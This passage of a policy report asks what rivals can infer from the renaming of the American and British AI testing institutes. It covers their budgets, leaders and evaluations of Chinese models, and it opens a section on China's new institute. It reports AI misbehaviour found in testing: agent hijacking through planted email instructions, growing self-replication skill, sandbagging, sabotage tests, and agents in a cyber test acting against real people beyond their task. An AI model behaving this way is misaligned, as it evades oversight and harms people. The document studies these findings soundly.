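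Governments can also move work elsewhere without editing an institute's mandate. Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave classified cyber testing to other parts of the government. This probably mattered more to the center's standing than the autumn renaming, but it did not change the center's name or list of tasks. An analyst therefore has to read the mandates of neighboring agencies too.

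### The consortium's new name and scope

The government-wide order came four months too late to explain another renaming. In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST had created the consortium alongside the institute so that companies, universities and other organizations could advise it on measuring AI safety.

The consortium's old name referred to an institute that had not existed under that title for almost a year, so a correction was due, and dropping the word "safety" adds little to what Lutnick's statement had already shown. An observer can learn more from the new scope. According to *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards, the consortium will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its work will include developing better ways to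 evaluate AI systems, supporting AI in scientific research, and promoting American AI technology.

That last aim fits poorly with safety testing, because a group that wants more people to adopt American AI has a reason to play down the technology's faults, although the companies in the original consortium had commercial interests as well. Existing members do not have to reapply, but they must sign an amendment accepting the changes, so the renaming also alters the terms on which outsiders take part.

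Some of the older concerns remain. Of the six new task groups, one covers chemical and biological security, another covers annotation for AI risks, and a third studies bias and the limitations of generative AI. The third is surprising because the administration had dropped broader social harms from the center's own tasks. The rest deal with evaluation methods, testing and documentation. None has a title that mentions loss of control. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* treats the change as part of a continuing move away from "safety", but reports that the consortium will keep some of its earlier work. This was the first news of the consortium in some time, so even a revival with a mixed agenda may give members more than they had before.

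### How Americans read the 2025 change

In an opinion article a month after Lutnick's statement, Carvao (2025) wrote that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy, saw much more continuity. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes its president, Brad Carson, as saying that the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name. Carson pointed to the center's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of domestic and foreign models, and took this as a sign that the administration thought innovation and security belonged together. The group wanted lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority,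 so it had some reason to stress what had stayed the same.

The clauses on voluntary agreements and on cyber, biological and chemical risks support Carson. They matter a great deal here because safety priority concerns severe risks like these. Most of what disappeared, such as standards for authenticating AI-generated content, dealt with other harms. A government could drop all of that and still work hard to keep AI from helping someone build a weapon.

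Carvao's reading draws on the clauses about the center's partners and its role abroad, and especially on Lutnick's words. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, Lutnick said the center would make sure that AI systems met "our national security standards". This makes it hard to tell which standards would be set aside if a test produced an inconvenient result for a valuable American product.

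The center's task of opposing foreign regulation is better evidence on that point than the quotation, because it is work the center must do. If other countries required more testing, American developers might have to slow down. A government that sends its AI testing center to argue against such rules seems to put speed ahead of caution, at least for its own companies. The phrase "burdensome and unnecessary" weakens this inference somewhat, since even a cautious government would oppose rules it thought useless.

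On the text alone, Carson better describes what the center would test, and Carvao better describes how much the administration wanted to give up because of the results. The text does not show whether the center had the funding and staff to do the testing.

### The clauses that single out rivals

Two of the six tasks are to study foreign AI. One covers its capabilities and spread, and the other covers its security flaws and "malign foreign influence". Neither task mentions China, but the news section of the same NIST page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

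These clauses may matter more to Beijing than the missing word "safety" because they can lead to action against Chinese companies. A report of a backdoor could give Washington or a third country grounds to restrict a Chinese model. The study of adoption means American officials are watching how widely Chinese systems spread. Lutnick's statement also lists the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, among the offices the center would work with.

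The new mandate makes cooperation riskier. A Chinese laboratory that found a dangerous flaw in its own model might want to warn American testers, since American models could have the same flaw. But the warning would go to an office whose job now includes finding weaknesses in Chinese AI. The 2023 founding announcement left China out of the planned partnerships but did not give the institute that job.

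The Biden administration used milder language than "dominance," but it shared part of the aim. When the Department of Commerce presented the institute's strategy in 2024, it said that societies upholding "human rights, safety, and trust" should write the rules for AI, which did little to invite China to help. The goal of dominance was also national policy before Lutnick applied it to the center. Trump had set the goal of "global AI dominance" in a January 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A rival that had already taken account of that order should give the word less weight when it reappeared in June.

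A week after Lutnick's statement, NIST summarized the change for its outside advisory committee on a slide with three points: the new name, the center's role as industry's contact, and its place inside NIST. The slide left out the statement's language about adversaries, foreign regulation and dominance. A Chinese analyst who saw only the slide would have formed a much milder impression than one who read the full statement.

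Even the full list shows more about rivalry than about how much the government prioritizes safety. A government very worried about AI would inspect foreign models, because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Americans as easily as a domestic one, but so would a government that cared only about winning, to learn how far ahead it was. The clauses should therefore change a rival's estimate of American caution only slightly. They may still affect whether the rival is willing to slow down, because it has to consider what the United States would do with the lead.

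## Checking money, staff, leadership and published work: the American center since 2025

The American center kept its testing tasks through both name changes, but a government can weaken an institute without changing its tasks, for example by leaving the top job empty or making decisions without consulting the testers. To tell a downgrade from a relabeling, an analyst has to measure what the institute has and does at more than one date and check whether those measurements changed when the name did.

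### Readings at two dates

A low figure is not the same as a fall, and two figures show a fall only if both count the same things. Public sources allow these readings for the American center:

| Indicator | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $15 million for the year, including half of a two-year loan (July 2026) | $10 million a year, without the loan (November 2026) |
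| Staff | Less than a third of the British institute's (July 2026) | Some departures, number not public (November 2026) |
| Director | Collin Burns for four days, then Chris Fall (April 2026) | Arvind Raman, acting (since July 2026) |
| Developers with testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI (August 2024) | Also Google, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) |
| Federal bodies in its security taskforce | Six in the launch announcement (November 2024) | More than ten agencies (May 2026) |
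| Published evaluations of Chinese models | Three from September 2025 to May 2026 | Three from July to September 2026 |

### Money and people

The published figures for the center's budget could easily lead an analyst to report a cut that never happened. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News put the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, puts it at about $15 million, and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the sources differ only on the American figure. Transformer's is higher because it includes a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years. Plotting the two figures together would show funding falling by a third, although both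 include the same $10 million from Congress.

Funding will drop by a third when the loan runs out, unless Congress replaces the money. The drop would follow from the terms of the loan, so a rival should not read it as a change in American intentions.

The comparison with Britain is more revealing, since the United States is home to most of the leading developers and would seem to need the larger testing body. But the center's budget is only part of what the country spends on testing AI, because other agencies also do this work, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department's laboratories.

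The public evidence on staff is thinner. ABC News mentions departures without saying how many people left. A year after the center dropped "safety" from its name, Transformer described its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

The center's clearest loss is in leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became director. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), which relays several news reports, attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. The administration was already in a dispute with the company and, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, had labeled it a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon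 use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The removal is therefore better evidence about that dispute than about AI safety. A rival can still learn a little from it. Few people are qualified to run such a center, so a government that cared a great deal about testing might have accepted a director from a company it disliked.

Chris Fall took over but resigned three months later, in July. Officials have confirmed only that he resigned. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and PYMNTS cites a report in The Hill that the job was always temporary. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked why the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors, but the letter also says that Fall resigned.

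Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held the post when the AP story appeared on November 8. The center therefore had no full-time director for at least three and a half months to speak for it when officials decided what to do about a model.

### Agreements with companies and agencies

Over the same period the center gained access to more developers. The 2024 agreements covered Anthropic and OpenAI, and by May 2026 it also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. That month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements, and Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The announcement was also missing from NIST's list of the center's news in late November.

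Deleting a web page does not cancel an agreement, and two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models as before. But a foreign analyst who relied on the official website would have missed the center's largest gain of the year.

The center also has more partners inside the government. In November 2024 it set up TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce that it chairs. Members share experts and equipment, develop tests together, and assess what AI could do in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional warfare. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health as the initial participants. According to a note on the same page, more than ten agencies had joined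 by May 2026. NIST does not say how it counts agencies, and having more members does not prove that the taskforce does more testing. Still, other departments had little reason to join a body they thought would soon close.

The center's findings from this access are harder to see. When developers release a major model, they usually publish a description of its tests, often called a system card. Transformer looked at the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute but none to the American center. The center's larger number of agreements had not yet led to visible results on those models, though it may have reported flaws privately or as classified information.

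### What the center found in Chinese models

Most of the center's published tests concern Chinese AI. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with leading American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models performed much worse and were less cost-effective, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026 (CAISI, 2026).

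CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the center works. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so the center could run it on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai's service. It reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. For comparison, it measured the abilities of American models with the companies' outer safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do.

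| Test (score out of 100) | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

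GLM-5.2 was far behind the American models in hacking and programming, but close to them on science questions. The center also combined its tests into a single scale. On that scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

The results for safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that lacked this malicious framing and involved building working attacks. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese ones. The center also tried publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent, such as planting instructions in an email, and none worked.

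Later in July the center and its British counterpart tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. On ExploitBench it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of 41 flaws.

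The center published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) quotes the assessment's main finding, that GLM-5.3 was then the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

A Chinese developer has good reason to believe the measurements. It has the same weights and could rerun the public tests, and the center reported GLM-5.2's favorable results as well as its embarrassing ones. But reports on a competitor's flaws are weak evidence of American caution. Every evaluation of a named model on NIST's list since June 2025 concerns a Chinese model. These reports include American models for comparison but don't assess whether they were safe to release. The list also includes two pre-release model tests conducted jointly with Britain, but both date from when the center was still US AISI.

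### Whether the center stopped publishing

The AP story said the center had "stopped publishing its research". If that were true, it would be strong evidence of a downgrade, since publishing takes little effort and an institute with results usually wants to share them. The claim stems from a real event. On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the president's new order on AI. According to Gizmodo's account of that report, officials were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. The center would continue to test models internally.

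The public record for June fits this account. On June 27 the newest evaluation on NIST's list of AI news was still the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the beginning of May. But the pause on Chinese models, if it ever covered them, was short. NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, and assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. The GLM-5.2 report came out 31 days after Z.ai released the model, and the GLM-5.3 report took 34 days, so there is no sign that the June instruction delayed the GLM-5.2 report. The center published evaluations of Chinese models faster after the pause than before it.

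It also published guidance devoted almost entirely to loss of control, a central subject in AI safety that the center's mandate does not mention. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) appeared in October, a few weeks before the AP story. (CISA is the federal agency for protecting civilian computer networks and infrastructure.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break through the operator's controls. It says companies should monitor their agents for unexpected activity, secure the monitors themselves, be able to shut an agent down, strengthen its containment before letting it resume, and notify the government. The guidance is better evidence than the mandate for a rival who wants to know whether American testers still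 take loss of control seriously.

So AP's statement is wrong as it stands. The mistake is easy to make, because in late November the news section of the center's front page still showed only the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. NIST's fuller list also omits some work, such as the 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking.

The center did stop publishing one narrower kind of finding, on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. The president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told it to examine this and publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complained in August that its latest evaluations no longer included such findings. The GLM-5.2 report supports this, with chapters on general ability, hacking, the security of agents and safeguards, but none on censorship. The omission matters for American policy on propaganda, but it has little to do with severe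 risks.

The June instruction may also have held back reports on American models. Outsiders cannot tell, because the center had not published a full evaluation of one since before it was first renamed. A rival loses more from the lack of these evaluations than from the missing pages on censorship, but the gap began at least a year before the instruction.

The first of these letters from Congress came in June, although AP dates Congress's questions to August. In it, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Khanna went further and asked for an explanation, by September 1, of the changes of director, the deleted web page and the blocked reports. He also asked how the department would measure the dangers of Chinese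 open-weight models without a permanent director, and whether the center would test them for propaganda in future. Members of both parties therefore pressed the center's case for publishing, but competition with China was a large part of both arguments.

### When the work moves elsewhere

An institute can shrink while its government does more testing. The June order gave classified cyber testing to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. According to Budd's letter, those agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order also lets companies choose to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. Gizmodo reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. According to PYMNTS,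 the White House also left the center out when it named the agencies behind Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

The center lost standing by this measure, but the government as a whole did not necessarily become less careful. By July the administration had used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Decisions like these require sacrifice, so a rival should take them more seriously than anything the center publishes. The GPT-5.6 delay is clearer evidence than the Anthropic case, which is hard to interpret because of the administration's feud with that company.

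Transformer found that the center had only a marginal role in these decisions. Fall was briefed on the Anthropic model's abilities, and the center seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence. Advisers and cabinet members with access to the president fought over the outcome. An observer watching only the center would have missed the strongest signs of American restraint that year. Seeing the restraint alone might also have led observers to wrongly credit the center's tests.

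Since then the center's leaders have moved closer to decision-makers. Reuters, citing The Information, wrote on October 12 that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November two former officials told AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

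Critics who spoke to AP fear the White House could change or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the center could gain prominence, and perhaps money. Events in 2026 support both views. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for the transfer, and the Anthropic decision shows how little influence a distant testing office can have. But Cairncross was also among the officials who had told the center to stop publishing in June, and the White House had removed Burns.

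Testers in the White House may have a better chance of stopping a dangerous release, while outsiders have less reason to trust what those testers publish. A rival can see the loss of trust more easily, but it could become more confident that the testers can stop a release if officials delayed an American model and published the test results behind the decision.

Two further arrangements could take over part of the center's role. In early October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Officials of that rank can act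 on a bad test result in ways that a NIST unit cannot. But Trump has also given Clayton the job of maintaining American leadership in AI, so Clayton has to weigh a bad result against the possibility that acting on it might reduce the American lead.

The second arrangement is a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies. Trump asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would check on them. If the accord leads the companies to test their models more seriously, American AI may become safer without any help from the center, but a foreign government would have to take the companies' word for it.

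### What a rival could work out from public sources

Using only public documents and news reports, an analyst in Beijing could establish that the center was doing more in late 2026 than when "safety" was removed from its name. It had agreements with more developers and more partners in government, and it published more often. There is no sign that Congress cut its funding. But it had lost steady leadership, some staff, and much of its independence from the White House.

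Most of those losses came between April and July 2026, at least ten months after the first renaming and two months before the second. An observer would have found little sign of a downgrade at either renaming, and would have missed the losses if they had stopped checking once the new name proved harmless.

The evidence varies in quality. The Chinese evaluations and the October guidance are public official documents. Much of what outsiders know about the June pause and the White House's role comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to help or hurt the center. No public source gives the exact number of staff who left or confirms that all five developers still hand over their models before release. The center's recent results on those models are secret, so a rival cannot check whether American officials have ever seen an alarming result and let the release go ahead.

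## When the name changes and the work continues: Britain's AI Security Institute

Analysts can check a renamed institute's work more easily in Britain than in the United States. The minister who renamed the British institute promised that its work would stay the same, and the institute has since published enough to test that promise.

### The speech, the press release and the letter

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in Munich on February 14, 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists were studying the most serious emerging risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. He also said losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic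 and "must be avoided at all costs".

Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would partner with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what frontier models could do in areas of science with civilian and military uses. It would also take a leading role in testing models from any country. Britain would share those results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

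Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. But the same release said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although ministers had listed bias among its subjects in 2023. The trade publication Computing printed the release's two statements side by side in *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

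The release also left out loss of control, which misled at least one careful reader. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on AI "running amok". The article first appeared just after midnight in London on the day of the speech. A foreign analyst who relied only on the release could easily have made the same mistake about the risk that matters most here.

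Ten days later, Kyle (2025) sent a fuller account to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee. He explained that other programs in the department would deal with bias, and repeated that some risks might come from AI models themselves. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement from the same day, described the new name as better reflecting "the priorities they have always focussed on".

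### What happened to the work

The institute's funding has stayed roughly level since the renaming, and its staff has probably grown. Singer and colleagues put its budget at £50 million a year around the time of the renaming, and the AI Security Institute now gives a figure of £66 million. DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that houses the institute, says the institute will receive £240 million over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year. This may not be a cut, because the £240 million comes from the department's research budget and the £66 million may include other funds. DSIT also reports that the institute has more than 100 technical staff. The earlier count of "more than 100" covered all full-time employees.

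Ministers committed the four-year budget after dropping the word "safety" from the institute's name, so the budget is better evidence than the name, though a later government could cut it.

The institute also kept studying loss of control. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, described laboratory tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. The success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The testers also found that some models could deliberately underperform in an evaluation when told to, a behavior known as sandbagging. However, the trade association techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were still unlikely to replicate themselves under real-world conditions.

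Another team at the institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as coding assistants. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models. An institute that cared only about criminals and hostile states would have little reason to run this experiment, since it tests for a danger that comes from the model itself.

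The clearest evidence came in November 2026, when the institute's two directors wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and they warned that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for a G20 agreement in 2027. A government that wanted to play down the danger would not have given its testers' warning so much publicity.

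The work on bias did disappear. Kyle's letter named two replacements: the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organizations adopt AI safely. Kyle did not describe either as testing frontier models for bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signaling that bias was no longer a priority, and that a range of harms might go unaddressed.

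Meyer went further and wrote that the institute had stopped watching societal risks altogether, which turned out to be wrong. By May 2025, techUK (2025) was describing the institute's research on social disruption and the manipulation of people's opinions. The institute's later study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants.

Kyle's assurance was therefore accurate about severe risks but not about bias. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), did not quite repeat it, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the institute's closer connection with national security extended to its leadership.

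In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after it had tightened internet access, started monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designed them (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). An observer who saw only the gap in testing might have mistaken this precaution for a downgrade caused by falling interest.

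This record is weak evidence of how much Britain would give up to reduce severe risks. Kyle promised in Munich that the tests would not be a "barrier to market access", and most of the leading developers are American, so Britain would lose little from a delayed release. By October 2026 ministers were going somewhat further. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. The government also said it would explore covering loss of control in its cybersecurity legislation, but did not commit to it.

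### Why that week

Kyle spoke days after the Paris AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", the subject of the Bletchley Park summit. According to Meyer, Vance warned against being too averse to risk. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, with Britain citing concerns about global governance and national security. Meyer saw the new name as part of a British strategy to align with President Trump.

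At least three other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A signal to Washington | Wording that suits the Trump administration, and less work on subjects it dislikes | Kyle disowned work on bias and free speech and praised US companies, but kept research on loss of control |
| A signal to voters | Emphasis on crime and economic growth | Both dominate the press release, and the new team works on crime |
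| A signal to hostile states | Military partners, and attention to foreign models | The institute works with the defense laboratory and tests Chinese models |
| A more accurate description | Little change in the work, and no reason to choose that week | Most work continued, but bias was dropped and the timing was striking |

The remark about free speech is the best evidence that Kyle had Washington in mind. The institute's 2023 plan covered disinformation and bias, but policing speech was not one of its tasks, so Kyle's denial makes more sense as an answer to people who suspected the institute of censorship. The Trump administration was an obvious audience, and Lutnick made a similar complaint about American officials that June.

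Vance's speech in Paris probably did not cause the change on its own. Kyle also announced a new team, a partnership with a defense laboratory and an agreement between the government and Anthropic, and officials could hardly have arranged all of these in a few days. They may have planned the new name with the Trump administration in mind before Vance spoke. But they were not copying an American name, since at the end of May American officials were still considering a name for their own institute that included "safety".

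The new name did not win lasting goodwill in Washington, if that was what Kyle hoped for. In September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that access returned after 17 days and that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. The request came 19 months after the Munich speech, so it is poor evidence of what Kyle intended, but it does show that a decision in Washington can reduce British testing even when Britain's own priorities have not changed.

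The press release plainly appeals to voters. It promises growth that will "put more money in people's pockets" and gives a lot of space to fraud and child abuse. That appeal does not explain why Kyle chose a security conference in Germany. A warning to hostile states would explain the setting better. Kyle spoke of state-sponsored hackers and mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek, though only as an example of how suddenly AI can advance. But the institute has not kept all its results on foreign models for allies. In 2026 it published findings that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

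Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, explained the new name by saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". The continuity of the work largely supports this, but "security" would have been just as accurate a year earlier, so his explanation doesn't account for the timing. Most likely, the new name fitted most of what the institute already did, and ministers chose the timing and wording to please Washington and reassure voters. If so, a rival can learn something about Britain's alliances from the renaming, but very little about how highly Britain prioritizes safety.

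### The defense ties

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, thought the agreement with the defense laboratory showed that Britain was turning to military uses of frontier AI. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate dangers such as adversaries extracting sensitive training data from a model. But Khlaaf feared that superficial tests would clear systems for military use before they were ready, and argued that evaluators had to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

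Ministers never answered this objection directly. Kyle's letter came closest, describing the laboratory's role as helping to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. That answers part of the objection, because testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon is different from approving it for the armed forces.

It does not answer the point about independence. In the written statement to Parliament, the government said the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with developers. It had also announced its agreement with Anthropic in the press release that introduced the new name. A separate unit made that agreement, but the same department was now seeking Anthropic's help with public services while its institute tested Anthropic's models. The institute has reported unwelcome results, finding weaknesses in the safeguards of every system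 it tested, but it depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

A Chinese official would probably care more about the defense laboratory than about the name. Kyle ended the speech by calling on the democratic world to "maintain our leadership in AI". That call and the promise to share test results with allies could make the institute look like part of an effort to stay ahead of China, even if its scientists mainly want to know whether models are dangerous.

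### One Chinese word for safety and security

The change of name can disappear in Chinese, because 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". A literal translation of the institute's name is 人工智能安全研究所 both before and after February 2025, and the English initials, AISI, also stayed the same. To keep the distinction, a translator would have to include the English words, add an explanation, or choose a narrower term such as 安保 (*anbao*), which usually refers to guarding people or places.

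It is unclear how Chinese outlets translated the new name, so an analyst in London should not assume that Chinese readers saw Britain abandon safety, or that they missed the change. Officials in Beijing who follow AI policy can read the English name, while colleagues who depend on a translated summary may see the same name before and after the change. Even a reader who never noticed the new name could learn about the defense laboratory, the crime team and the tests of foreign models, which are much easier to translate and more informative than the name.

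The ambiguity affects English-speaking analysts too. When they translate *anquan* in a Chinese policy as "safety", they choose one meaning of a word that could also refer to national security or computer network security. They have to look at the tasks in the document to see which meaning its writers intended.

Even without a language barrier, readers drew opposite conclusions from the new name. Meyer thought the British institute's mandate had become narrower. An analyst at the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wrote in July 2026 that the name reflected a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. The analyst also dated the change to January 2025, a month too early (OECD, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)*, 2026). The British government's register, in its entry for the *AI Safety Institute*, marks the old body as "closed" and gives the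 reason, a changed name, only in a second field. An automated count of closures could therefore include an institute that had never stopped working.

A reader in Beijing could also mistake Kyle's reassurance to Washington for proof that Britain had stopped worrying about dangerous AI. Britain did want to stay close to the United States, but the institute continued its research on severe risks. A government's loyalty to an ally and its concern about such risks are best judged separately.

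An analyst who keeps watching can correct a mistaken first impression. Suppose that, as in the earlier worked example, the removal of "Safety" from the institute's name lowered an analyst's belief that Britain gave safety high priority from 40% to 25%. Suppose also that the continued research on loss of control and the four-year budget are together three times as likely from a government that gives safety high priority as from one that does not. With these invented figures, the analyst's belief would rise to 50%, higher than before the renaming.

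## Judging a newly created institute: China's AI Safety and Development Association

An analyst can judge a renamed institute by comparing its old mandate, budget and output with the new ones. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was new when it appeared in Paris in February 2025, so judging it means finding out who founded it, who pays for it, what it is allowed to do, whom it addresses and what it has produced. Much of the evidence comes from the founders themselves, and there is very little about its funding.

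### Rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai

Chinese scientists were asking for a national institute before the government backed one. In June 2024, several Chinese panelists welcomed the idea at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. Elmgren and Guest report in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that a month later the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly called for an institute. Yao is China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu.

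That July the Communist Party's leaders held their Third Plenum, a meeting to set economic and social plans for the next five years, and called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. *2024 in Review*, by the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, notes that they grouped AI safety with natural disasters, biological security and cybersecurity. They did not specify which AI risks they meant. Singer and colleagues found that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, none of which has much to do with losing control of an AI system. But a senior official in Jiangsu province, discussing the same goal in the party newspaper People's Daily, called for research on "frontier safety technology".

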